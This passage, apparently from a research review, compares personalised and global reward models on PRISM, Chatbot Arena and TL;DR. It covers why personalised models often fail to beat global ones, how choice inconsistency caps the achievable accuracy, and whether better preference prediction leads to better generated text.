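| PRISM, filtered | Ryan and colleagues, personas | 8B | 378 unseen | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 63.1 ± 1.7 | −1.2 | 95% interval |
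| PRISM, filtered | Zhang and colleagues, P-GenRM | 8B | 378 unseen | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 65.3 ± 0.6 | +2.0 | Standard error, 5 runs |
| PRISM | Rezk and colleagues, PReF | 0.5B | 139 unseen | 64.5 ± 0.4 | 62.7 ± 0.6 | −1.8 | Spread between runs |
| PRISM | *One Adapts to Any*, Meta Reward Modeling | 8B, frozen | 1,287, half unseen | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 64.9 ± 0.2 | +0.5 | Spread over 20 splits |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues, VRF | 0.6B | 1,246, half unseen | 60.1 ± 0.5 | 61.8 ± 0.3 | +1.7 | Spread over 5 runs |
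| Arena, filtered | Ryan and colleagues, personas and examples | 8B | 89 unseen | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 69.7 ± 5.3 | +1.4 | 95% interval |
| Arena, filtered | Zhang and colleagues, P-GenRM | 8B | 89 unseen | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 72.7 ± 1.9 | +5.5 | Standard error, 5 runs |
| Arena | Xu and colleagues, PerSPL | 8B, frozen | Unseen users | 78.1 ± 3.0 | 81.0 ± 2.4 | +2.9 | Spread over 5 runs |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs | *One Adapts to Any*, Meta Reward Modeling | 8B, frozen | 40, half unseen | 67.8 ± 0.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 | +1.0 | Spread over 20 splits |
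| TL;DR, 150 pairs | Lee and colleagues, VRF | 0.6B | 40, half unseen | 60.9 ± 0.5 | 62.9 ± 1.1 | +2.0 | Spread over 5 runs |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs | Xu and colleagues, PerSPL | 8B, frozen | Unseen users | 64.3 ± 3.8 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | +5.8 | Spread over 5 runs |

The ± figures are not interchangeable. A spread between runs shows how much the result depends on random choices in training or in splitting the data, but it does not fully reflect how much the result might change with a different group of people.

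### Why the studies disagree

Most later papers have a global model about as accurate as that of Ryan and colleagues, but they test it on different pairs. Four of the five PRISM studies report an accuracy between 63% and 65% for the global model, and only Lee and colleagues report a clearly lower one. The prompt-only version of SynthesizeMe reached 63.7% in *One Adapts to Any* and 55.2% in Ryan and colleagues' own test, both with Llama 3.1 8B. Filtering is the most likely reason for most of that difference, although it affects judges more than trained models. A global model that scores 64% on unfiltered pairs is therefore probably weaker than one that scores 64% on PersonalRewardBench.

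The amount of training data each team used fits this explanation. Ryan and colleagues trained their global model on nearly all of PRISM except the test pairs. *One Adapts to Any* trained its global model on half of the data from half of the users, or about a quarter of the total, and did not adjust the underlying language model. Lee and colleagues used even fewer pairs. Every team had a reason to hold data back, since a test on unseen users needs people whose data was not used in training. But a company with all this data would train its global model on all of it.

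Differences in the base model also distort the ranking of the personalised methods. In their comparison, Xu and colleagues ran VPL and PAL on GPT-2 and OPT-350M, the small, old language models specified in those methods' original code, but used representations from an 8B reward model for the other methods. PAL's score of 58.4% on Chatbot Arena, 20 points below the global model's, is therefore weak evidence about PAL's design. *One Adapts to Any* gave most methods the same 8B representations, and VPL and the global model practically tied on PRISM.

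The gains over the global model also tend to come from papers that introduce the winning method, as with Meta Reward Modeling, VRF, P-GenRM and PerSPL. Rezk and colleagues compared existing methods without proposing a new personalised reward model, and the global model won. Dong and colleagues, who also had no method of their own, found a 4-point gain on TL;DR, but for only five annotators, each with thousands of labels.

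### The worst-served users

Average accuracy could hide a group of users whom the model serves badly, so *One Adapts to Any* ranked unseen PRISM users by how accurately the model predicted their choices. For the worst-served 10%, Meta Reward Modeling averaged 37.9% accuracy, well below guessing, and the other methods did worse. The paper attributes the improvement to giving extra weight in training to users whose choices are hard to predict. Without the extra weight, accuracy was 37.2%.

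Users can end up at the bottom of such a ranking by chance. Suppose the model is equally good for everybody, with a true accuracy of 65%, and each user has ten independent test pairs. (The average PRISM participant wrote 19 prompts, and half of each user's data went into the test.) For some users, the model will still predict only three or four pairs correctly. The table compares the published results with those expected under these assumptions.

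| Unseen users, ranked by accuracy | Meta Reward Modeling | If all users were equally predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 52.8% |

Chance alone could explain the whole pattern. That doesn't prove that the model serves everyone equally well, because pairs from the same conversation are not independent and some users have more pairs than others. But these figures provide no evidence that PRISM contains a badly served minority, or that the extra weight in training helps one.

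Results for larger groups are more reliable. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM users' preferences into clusters with 18 to 930 test pairs each. P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across the clusters, well above the 38% reported earlier, and the average over clusters was almost the same as the average over pairs. However, the clusters are based on preferences that the model inferred, so a user whose preferences it inferred wrongly could be in the wrong cluster.

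To measure the benefit of personalisation for minority users, researchers would have to identify those users before the test by how often they disagree with other people about the same answers. PRISM's users share too few prompts for that, and TL;DR has too few annotators.

### How large the gain is

On PRISM, the differences in the table range from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.0. The two least doubtful comparisons gave different results. Adding personas to a strong global model brought no gain, while P-GenRM, helped by better reasoning, beat a similar model by 2 points. Averaging many evaluations extends P-GenRM's lead to nearly 5 points but requires running the model 24 times for each decision.

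Personalisation may help more on Chatbot Arena. P-GenRM and PerSPL both gain roughly 2 to 6 points there, but with a few hundred test pairs, the true gain could be close to zero or considerably larger. On TL;DR, the gains are 1 to 3 points when PerSPL is compared with the stronger global model from *One Adapts to Any*.

For one person, these are small numbers. A gain of 2 points means that the model predicts one more choice in every fifty correctly.

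## Why a personalised model can lose to the global one

Personalised reward models often predict real people's choices less accurately than a global model does. With unlimited data this should never happen, because a personalised model could learn to score every answer as the global one does. But people want many of the same things, each person supplies few choices and does not always make the same choice twice, and some training methods fail to use the information in those choices. Researchers have measured some of these causes but only suspect others.

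### Too few independent choices

Ryan and colleagues tested how much each extra preference pair helps a personalised judge on Chatbot Arena. They built SynthesizeMe prompts from 2 to 15 of a user's pairs, then had Llama 3.3 70B predict the same user's other choices. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 points per extra pair, and five pairs were enough to beat the same judge with no information about the user. In the main test, the global model was still 9.5 points ahead of the personalised judge. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate, closing that gap would take about 12 more pairs from each user.

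Each point on this curve covers a different group of users. The test with 15 past pairs could include only users who had at least that many, while the benchmark's median user has seven pairs in total. Frequent voters may be easier or harder to predict than other users, however many pairs the prompt contains.

On PRISM, accuracy did not rise in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this is because PRISM participants held at most six conversations, so extra pairs mostly come from longer conversations on the same few topics. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing extra pairs from an old conversation with the same number from new ones.

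Lee and colleagues gave their models 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 pairs from each unseen PRISM user. VRF was the most accurate with every number of pairs. Its lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest with one pair, at 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 points in their main test, where unseen users had nearly ten pairs on average. One choice reveals very little about a person, so VRF's lead with one pair probably comes mostly from a better estimate of what people in general like. Lee and colleagues similarly credit the shared features, which let a new user benefit from other people's choices.

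More labels also improve the global model. On Reddit TL;DR, Lee and colleagues raised the number of training pairs per seen user from 100 to 150. The global model's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.9% and LoRe's from 61.3% to 61.7%, so LoRe's lead shrank from 1.8 points to 0.8. Results varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points between runs, so the size of the change is uncertain, but there is no sign that personalised models benefit more from extra labels in this range.

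Some personalised methods lose to the global model even when they have many labels. In the TL;DR test by Rezk and colleagues, ten training users supplied about 2,100 pairs each and every new user supplied 100. VPL reached 68.7% and PReF 65.3%, both below the global model's 73.7%. PAL and LoRe beat the global model easily, although the labels may follow an artificial style rule.

A model that learns from only one person needs far more data than PRISM has for each participant. Shenfeld and colleagues found that such a model needed over 500 pairs from the user to reach its full accuracy. PRISM participants produced an average of 44 pairs in about 70 minutes, including the survey, so 500 pairs would take about 13 hours at that pace.

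Sparse data can also make people look more different than they are. Gârbacea and colleagues could not distinguish the personal rankings of 57% of their Chatbot Arena users from random orderings of the language models. The correlations between personal and overall rankings had a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with the 0.23 expected from shuffling 20 models at random. A personalised reward model trained on so few votes may likewise fit chance patterns rather than the user's preferences.

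### No one else judged the same answers

When several people judge the same pair of answers, a model can learn how strongly people in general prefer one answer to the other, and then identify the users who differ. Suppose most people rate answer A 1 point above answer B, but one user's taste reduces that lead to 0.7. If many others have judged the pair, the model can learn the 1-point lead from their votes. In PRISM, the model has to estimate the lead from the text of the answers, and an error of half a point would be larger than the 0.3-point effect of the user's taste.

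Missing prompt overlap is a real problem in principle, but the evidence that it explains the losses on PRISM is weak. PReF depends most directly on overlap, yet it was the best personalised method in the full PRISM test by Rezk and colleagues. Lee and colleagues left PReF out of their test with one to nine pairs because its performance was unstable, but that could have been due to either missing overlap or the small number of pairs. LoRe does not need overlap and still failed to beat the best global model.

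Researchers could test this directly with Community Alignment by training one model on prompts that many annotators judged and another on the same number of pairs from prompts that only one person judged. If overlap matters, the first model should predict the same people's held-out choices better.

### Much of what people choose is shared quality

On TL;DR, the most active annotators mostly agree with the majority, and a global model can learn these shared preferences from every annotator's pairs. A personalised model has to learn them too, and any accuracy it loses on them hurts its overall performance considerably.

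Suppose shared quality determines 80% of choices and personal taste the other 20%. A personalised model raises accuracy on the taste-based choices from 50% to 70%, which adds 4 points to overall accuracy. If learning about individuals lowers its accuracy on the other choices by 5 points, overall accuracy falls by 4 points, which cancels the gain.

A personalised model can lose to the global one by splitting its training data. On average, a PRISM user seen in training has 9.1 training pairs. In each pass through the data, VRF uses 3.0 of these to infer the user's tastes and the other 6.1 to train the scores. It redraws the split for every pass, so no pair is permanently excluded from training the scores, but a global model can learn from all 9.1 each time.

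*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) measured how much different kinds of personal information add to predictions of how people rank answers. The largest gains in accuracy were only 0.13 points each, from participants' concrete feedback in other conversations (interval 0.02 to 0.24) and from their past preferences for particular models (interval including zero). Adding some of the participants' slider ratings to the concrete feedback lowered accuracy by 0.33 points.

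Personal information was more useful for predicting ratings than for predicting the order of the answers. Giving each person their own feature weights reduced the squared error by 2.1 squared rating points but did not detectably change the predicted order. People therefore differ partly in how generously they rate, which pairwise accuracy does not measure.

These small gains fit the view that most preferences are shared, but they don't prove it. A person's taste could matter a lot and still be too hard to estimate from a few conversations.

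### People do not always repeat their choices

In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 51 of 75 choices, or 68%, after three days. To turn this into a noise ceiling, suppose that each person has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability q each time. The two choices match if the person picks the favourite twice or the other answer twice:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8.

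A model that always knew the person's favourite would then correctly predict 80% of their choices. The same calculation gives 85% for pairs where people originally found one answer much better (they repeated 34 of 46 choices) and 71% where they found it slightly better (17 of 29).

The 80% depends on several assumptions:

- **Every pair is equally hard.** If people were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also repeat 68% of their choices, but the ceiling would be only 68%. A mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling somewhere between 68% and 80%.
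- **The two choices are independent.** If people remembered their first answer and repeated it, they would look more consistent than they are, and the true ceiling would be lower.
- **Tastes stayed the same.** If some people really changed their minds within three days, a model that only had to predict choices from the first session could do better than 80%.
- **Nobody answered "about the same" on the repeat.** The scale allowed this answer, and it would have counted as a failure to repeat. In the main data, people gave it 18% of the time. If they did so equally often in the retest, they repeated about 83% of their remaining choices, and q would be 0.91.

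The sample is also small. With 75 independent comparisons, a 95% interval for the repeat rate is about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to q between 0.69 and 0.88. The answers were unusual too, because the researchers had selected pairs in which one answer made substantial use of the person's memories. The figure makes a ceiling well below 100% plausible, but it is not an estimate of PRISM's ceiling.

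If the highest achievable accuracy on PRISM were 80% rather than 100%, a global model with 64.5% accuracy could gain at most 15.5 points instead of 35.5. Some of that gain would come from better predicting the preferences users share, so personalising could add even less.

Inconsistent choices harm personalised models most, because the personal part of the model cannot average out errors across many people. A model needs about three times as many labels to identify which of two sides a person is on if their choices are 80% consistent rather than 90%, and about nine times as many if they are 70% consistent, to do so equally reliably.

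People may also disagree most where each person is least sure. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants judged some moral scenarios more than once. Their answers were less stable on harder scenarios, and participants agreed much less with one another on the scenarios with unstable answers. If the same is true of chatbot answers, the pairs that seem to offer the most room for personalisation also have the lowest noise ceiling.

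Whether researchers ask for ratings or rankings can also change which answer a person prefers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes annotators whose ratings of two answers contradicted their direct ranking of them. They tended to explain their rankings by differences between the answers, such as one being "a bit unnatural", and their ratings mostly by what was good about each answer. PRISM's pairs come from ratings, so some of the preferences might have been reversed if participants had compared the answers directly.

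*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that people often have no settled preference and form a judgement on the spot from whatever cues are in front of them. The paper bases this argument on the psychology of choice and does not measure how often this happens in preference data. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) provides some experimental support. Its researchers swapped annotators' recorded preferences, and the annotators did not notice. Reward models trained on unstable labels showed no visible change in standard evaluation metrics, so a developer might not realise the labels were unreliable.

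### Disagreement between people is a different measure

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts, which is consistent with correctness deciding more choices in some fields than in others.

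The paper treats 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agree, as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, but that is too low. When two of three experts prefer a report, a model that sides with them matches two of the three choices, even though only one of the three pairs of experts agrees. By the same arithmetic as for repeated choices, the best global model could predict between 71% and 83% of individual choices, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread. A personalised model could in principle do better, up to the noise ceiling.

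These experts agreed with each other slightly more often than the ten people in the retest agreed with themselves. This comparison doesn't rule out personal taste, because the two groups judged different kinds of answers on different scales. To find out how much disagreement is taste, researchers need to measure both how often different people agree and how often one person repeats a choice, using the same answers.

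### Taste, ambiguity and error

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It also distinguishes systematic from random variation, and a model can learn only the systematic kind. A disagreement is useful to a personalised reward model only if it reflects something lasting about the user.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagree in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of each answer. The researchers counted a pair of answers as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

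| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
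| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The paper concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences and far fewer from annotators' mistakes. Style, complexity or an unclear prompt played a part in more than 75% of the disagreements. This is encouraging for personalisation, since a reward model can easily recognise length and format.

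But reading two answers cannot show whether an annotator who chose the longer one would do so again next week, or on another subject. Some of the disagreement about length may therefore come from annotators choosing inconsistently. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes of disagreement in a further 50 pairs from each dataset, their labels agreed moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

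A user's past choices may not show what they mean by an unclear prompt. If someone asks a chatbot to "pretend to be" a database server, they may want a playful description or simulated database output, and their earlier preference for short answers does not show which they want. If two annotators disagree because only one of them noticed a mistake, a global model that is better at recognising mistakes would help both.

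Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. In theory, a Bradley-Terry model should give two equally popular answers the same score. Pairwise accuracy does not reveal this overconfidence.

### One choice does not reveal its reason

Ryan and colleagues use the term "preference attribution" for the problem of working out whether a person chose an answer for its length, tone or advice.

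More choices can quickly narrow down what a user cares about. Suppose a user cares about only one of ten qualities, and on every pair each quality is equally likely to favour either answer. There are nine wrong explanations for the user's choices, and each choice rules out about half of those that remain. On average, about one is left after three choices and 0.3 after five. The narrowing is slower with real answers, because long ones also tend to contain more lists and caveats. A choice that fits a preference for length therefore often fits a preference for lists or caveats too. And if the user sometimes contradicts their own taste, a single conflicting choice is not enough to rule an explanation out.

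SynthesizeMe tries to solve this problem by writing explanations and testing them, but the explanations did not reliably improve accuracy. With the 70B model, the judge scored 54.4% on PRISM with no information about the user, 53.8% with only a written persona and 57.8% with only examples of past choices. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 56.7%, 53.7% and 62.0%. With the 8B model, however, the persona alone raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 57.4%. Where personas did not help, they may often have been wrong about why users made their choices, or they may have been too short to include useful detail.

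Another option is to ask people for their reasons, as Zhang and colleagues did in Community Alignment, where they collected written explanations for 44% of the choices. These explanations could show whether length or content decided a choice, but people may not know what swayed them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the reasons from a participant's other conversations had an estimated effect of −0.17 points on accuracy.

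### When the model ignores the user

Some models fail to use even the information that the choices contain. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can learn to ignore its description of the user, a failure known as posterior collapse. VPL's encoder then gives everyone practically the same latent vector, and VPL becomes a global model.

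To detect this failure, Kim and Kim reversed all of a user's choices, as if the user had the opposite taste. In a working model, the average latent vector changed sign. In a failed one, it stayed the same. When they replaced the latent vector with random noise, the failed model predicted choices just as well.

The next table shows their results for simulated users, based on UltraFeedback, who value different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty. "Active" is the share of the latent vector's numbers that vary noticeably between users. The last column is for Kim and Kim's own method, which trains the encoder to reverse the vector when the choices are reversed.

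| Types of user and model size | Global model | VPL | Active in VPL | Kim and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% |
| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% |

With four types of user, VPL made no use of the latent vector at any setting Kim and Kim tried, and fixing this added more than 4 points. With two types, the vector did vary between users, but VPL still did no better than the global model, so a vector that varies between users doesn't guarantee an improvement.

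Kim and Kim suspect two causes. Noisy choices and complicated texts may make it hard for the encoder to learn anything stable, so the scoring network learns to ignore it. The scoring network may also predict well enough from the prompt and answer alone. The second explanation fits the results on a toy task about pets, where VPL reached 99.7% accuracy with the 3B model but 75.3% with the more capable 8B model. The experiments give less support to noisy human feedback as a cause, because GPT-4's ratings determined all the UltraFeedback users' choices.

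This failure may explain why VPL nearly tied with the global model in one PRISM test. It does not explain VPL's larger losses on PRISM, because a model that merely ignored its users should have matched an equally well-trained global model. In the test by Rezk and colleagues, VPL trailed the global model by nearly 10 points in their main table, which uses one test pair per user, and by about 4 points on all the test pairs.

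### Unstable estimates of the user

VRF's results show that a personalised model's performance depends heavily on how it estimates and uses a person's tastes. Lee and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, and every version in the table except the global model still had access to the user's past choices.

| Version | PRISM | TL;DR, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full VRF | 61.8% | 62.9% |
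| Simple average of the user's pairs, ignoring their precision | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| No penalty for departing from the prior | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Standard prior instead of one learned from the population | 60.2% | 61.1% |
| No penalty for features that are too similar | 58.2% | 61.2% |
| No discount for uncertain predictions | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| Global model | 60.1% | 60.9% |

On PRISM, VRF beat the global model by 1.7 points, but removing either the discount or the penalty for similar features made it lose by 1.9. On TL;DR, four of the five changes brought VRF to within 0.3 points of the global model. Knowing the user's past choices was therefore not enough to beat the global model, and seemingly small training decisions determined whether VRF won or lost.

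Lee and colleagues argue that earlier methods are unreliable because they give each user a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty. This can make a model overconfident, since the best fit to one or two choices may be extreme. As evidence, they compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. If a model gives each prediction in a set an 80% probability of being right but only 70% are right, its calibration error on that set is 10 points. On PRISM, the average error was 8.4 points for the global model and 2.7 for VRF. On TL;DR, VRF reduced the error from 13.5 points to 7.6 with 100 pairs per seen user, but with 150 pairs its error was slightly larger than the global model's (12.2 against 11.6).

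This comparison does not test the argument about user weights, because the global model has none. Its overconfidence must come from something else, such as overfitting a small training set. A comparison with LoRe or PReF would test the argument better, because they give each user a single set of weights. The ablations show that VRF's components matter, but overconfident user weights remain a plausible, untested explanation for why the earlier methods lose.

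### What more data and better methods could change

More data or a better method cannot give a personalised model an advantage on pairs where everyone prefers the same answer, or make a person's choices more consistent. If inconsistency and agreement about quality explain most of the choices in PRISM, even an ideal personalised model would beat an ideal global one by only a few points.

More data could help most with the shortage of choices and the uncertainty about the reasons for them, provided the new choices cover different subjects. Selecting questions carefully, as PReF does, would reduce the number of choices needed. The unjudged answers that Xu and colleagues add to training require no further choices from the user, but they also contain no new information about that user. Having more users judge answers to the same prompts would make it easier to separate a person's taste from the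 general appeal of an answer.

Asking a person the same question more than once would let researchers measure the noise ceiling, and could also give a model cleaner training labels. If a person picks their favourite 80% of the time, the majority of three independent choices identifies it about 90% of the time. But this uses three judgements on one pair, and judgements on three different pairs would often reveal more about the person's tastes.

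Kim and Kim's repair and VRF's ablations suggest that ignored latent vectors and unstable estimates need better methods. A better method could also protect what the model has learned about shared quality. Eldagla and colleagues penalise the population's weights and each user's deviation separately, so a developer can keep the deviations small when users have supplied few pairs, without weakening the shared part of the model.

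## Whether better prediction leads to better answers

Predicting a user's choices more accurately helps that user only if it leads to better new answers. When Rezk and colleagues used personalised reward models to guide a language model as it wrote, the more accurate reward models did not lead to better text. Tests in which a reward model picks one of several finished answers look more promising, but language models rather than users judged the results.

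### Steering text without retraining

A developer could train a separate language model on each user's reward scores, but Rezk and colleagues consider this computationally infeasible for a large number of users. Two other methods need less computation and leave the language model unchanged.

One way to use a personalised reward model is best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N answers and the user sees the one their reward model scores highest. With two answers that are as easy to tell apart as the test pairs were, a personalised model with 65% pairwise accuracy gives the user the answer they prefer 65% of the time, compared with 63% for a global model with 63% accuracy and 50% for a random pick. However, the language model has to finish all N answers before the user sees one, and Rezk and colleagues think this delay rules the method out for personalised text.

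Reward-guided decoding applies the reward while the language model is writing. Language models produce text one token at a time. At each step, the method takes the most probable next tokens and gives each one a score:

score = log(probability of the token) + λ × (reward for the text so far, including the token).

Each possible next token is scored by adding λ times its reward to its log-probability, and the token with the highest score becomes part of the answer. Suppose a letter could begin with "Dear", with a probability of 0.6 (log-probability −0.51), or "Hi", with a probability of 0.3 (log-probability −1.20). The user likes casual letters, so the reward is 1 for "Hi" and 0 for "Dear". If λ is 1, "Hi" is chosen because it scores −0.20 and "Dear" scores −0.51. If λ is 0.5, the score for "Hi" falls to −0.70, so "Dear" is chosen.

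A reward model normally learns from complete answers, but here it has to score partial ones. It is hard to tell much from the first word of a letter about whether the user will like the rest. GenARM addresses this problem by training a reward model to score individual tokens, but Rezk and colleagues found the same mismatch between accuracy and text quality with it.

### Policy accuracy

Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy to check whether the combined score is still higher for the answers users prefer. They sum the decoding score over all the tokens of each answer, then count how often the user's preferred answer has the higher total. This total includes the language model's own probabilities and the reward for every unfinished version of the answer.

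The table shows results for their version of TL;DR, whose labels may follow an artificial style rule. The last two columns are for language models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Global model | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
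| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| Language model with no reward | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all its accuracy. With every other reward model in the table, the combined score ranked answers less accurately than the language model alone.

The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well reward model accuracy predicts policy accuracy. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the two larger ones. At 0.31, of two methods picked at random, the one with the more accurate reward model also has the higher policy accuracy about 65% of the time. At 0.08, this falls to 54%. On PRISM, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.29.

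The PRISM results are less striking than the paper suggests. The paper describes a "complete ranking inversion" because VPL had the highest policy accuracy, although its reward model was 9.5 points less accurate than the global one. But VPL's policy accuracy was only 1.9 points higher than the global model's with the smallest language model, and it was 0.7 points lower with the largest. With only 139 test pairs, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

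Answer length may also distort policy accuracy. In the paper's formulas, the score for the language model alone is an average over tokens, while the reward-guided scores are sums. Summing log-probabilities, which are negative, penalises longer answers even when users prefer them. Some of the apparent drop in accuracy from adding a reward could therefore be due to this difference in scoring.

### Users' own titles as the yardstick

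Policy accuracy still concerns answers that already exist. To evaluate new text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark in which the users are researchers and the task is to write a paper's title from its abstract. Each generated title is compared with the one the researcher gave the paper. In the preference pairs, the researcher's own title counts as preferred and the title of a paper on a similar subject as rejected. The benchmark has 485 researchers for training and 126 unseen ones, with about 49 pairs each.

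The main measure of quality, ROUGE-1, is the word overlap between the generated title and the real one. If both have eight words and share four, the score is 50. The table shows average scores for language models of four sizes. All the reward models had 0.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward and no examples | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
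| Global model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, training weights and features together | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 40.9 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| LoRe, training them in turn | 85.0% | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

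The global model was 19 points more accurate than the first version of LoRe, but the two led to equally good titles. The second version of LoRe matched the global model's accuracy but led to worse titles, although its scores varied by 8 to 12 points between runs. Across all the methods, neither pairwise accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted ROUGE-1. The rank correlations were between −0.02 and −0.16.

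The way the pairs were built may explain much of this. In Pref-LaMP, the rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the researcher's taste. A language model writing a title from the abstract can already make it fit, so a reward model that gets better at this check has higher pairwise accuracy but does little to improve the generated titles. Pairs of titles for the same paper that differ only in style would better test whether higher accuracy leads to better titles.

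The choice of λ may also have kept the reward's effect small. Rezk and colleagues chose λ for each model using a combined measure of word overlap, fluency and policy accuracy, which penalises a reward that pushes the text far from what the language model would have written.

In-context personalisation, which put eight of the user's past examples in the prompt, was the best method for the two larger language models. With 7 billion parameters and the most relevant examples, it scored 2.9 points higher than the best reward-guided method. With 3 billion parameters, it scored 1.7 points higher. The two smaller models did better with a reward model than with examples. Using more than eight examples raised scores further, with no sign of a limit for the larger models. The leading chatbots use much larger models than any in this test, so the trend suggests that examples in the prompt would suit them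 better than a reward model.

In the earlier experiments, past choices in a prompt barely helped a language model predict new ones. The Pref-LaMP result may be different because its examples include titles that the researcher wrote, which a language model can imitate. A PRISM participant's history contains only a chatbot's answers and the participant's ratings of them.

Some of the advantage may come from subject matter rather than style, because researchers often write several papers on one subject and their past titles contain words likely to appear in the next one. Filling the prompt with other authors' titles from the same field would show how much of the gain is personal, but the paper does not include this baseline. The comparison also favours in-context personalisation because the 7-billion-parameter model processes the examples directly, while the reward models that learned from them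 were much smaller.

### When a reward model judges its own output

Earlier work on reward-guided decoding reported much better results. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to a circular test, in which researchers used the same reward model to guide the text and to judge whether it had improved.

If a reward model only counted commas, guided decoding would produce text with more commas, and the reward model would score that text above the original almost every time. The high win rate would show that the guidance had worked as designed, but not that anyone liked the result.

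Rezk and colleagues repeated this kind of test on Pref-LaMP. They measured how often each reward model scored the title it had guided above the one the language model wrote without guidance. This win rate was at least 99.8% for GenARM and 99.9% for the better global model at every size. Yet with the 3-billion-parameter language model, GenARM's titles had a lower ROUGE-1 than unguided titles (43.3 versus 44.9). The first version of LoRe had a win rate of only about 74%, although its titles were as good as the global model's.

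Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because the reward model does not influence the answers it is tested on. A fair test of generated text also needs a judge that was not used to guide the generation.

### Choosing among finished answers

Lee and colleagues tested best-of-8 sampling with a separate judge. A language model first described the taste that each of VRF's learned features represented, such as "conversational & natural". GPT-5 mini then answered unseen PRISM users' prompts in eight of these styles, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. GPT-5.1, given the user's survey profile, compared each personalised method's choice with the global model's. VRF had the best win rate in every group of users, including those with only three to five past pairs.

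This design favours VRF, because the candidate answers differ in exactly the styles its features represent. Ordinary answers from one language model are much more alike, so any reward model has less to choose between. The judge also relied on survey profiles, but PRISM participants' survey answers correlated only weakly with what they said had influenced their choices. The paper reports win rates relative to the lowest one, so the size of VRF's advantage over the global model is unclear.

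*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of new answers. For each of the benchmark's 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the asker's list of requirements and one that violated it. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, with average scores between 4.3 and 5 out of 5. The answers written to follow the requirements averaged about 4.9 for meeting them, and those written to violate them averaged about 1.5.

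The researchers ranked six general reward models by their accuracy on these pairs, then by how well they guided a small language model. In one test, the language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one (best-of-16). In the other, they trained the language model on the reward model's scores by reinforcement learning. A larger language model judged the results against the asker's list. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For the two parts of PersonalRewardBench, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14.

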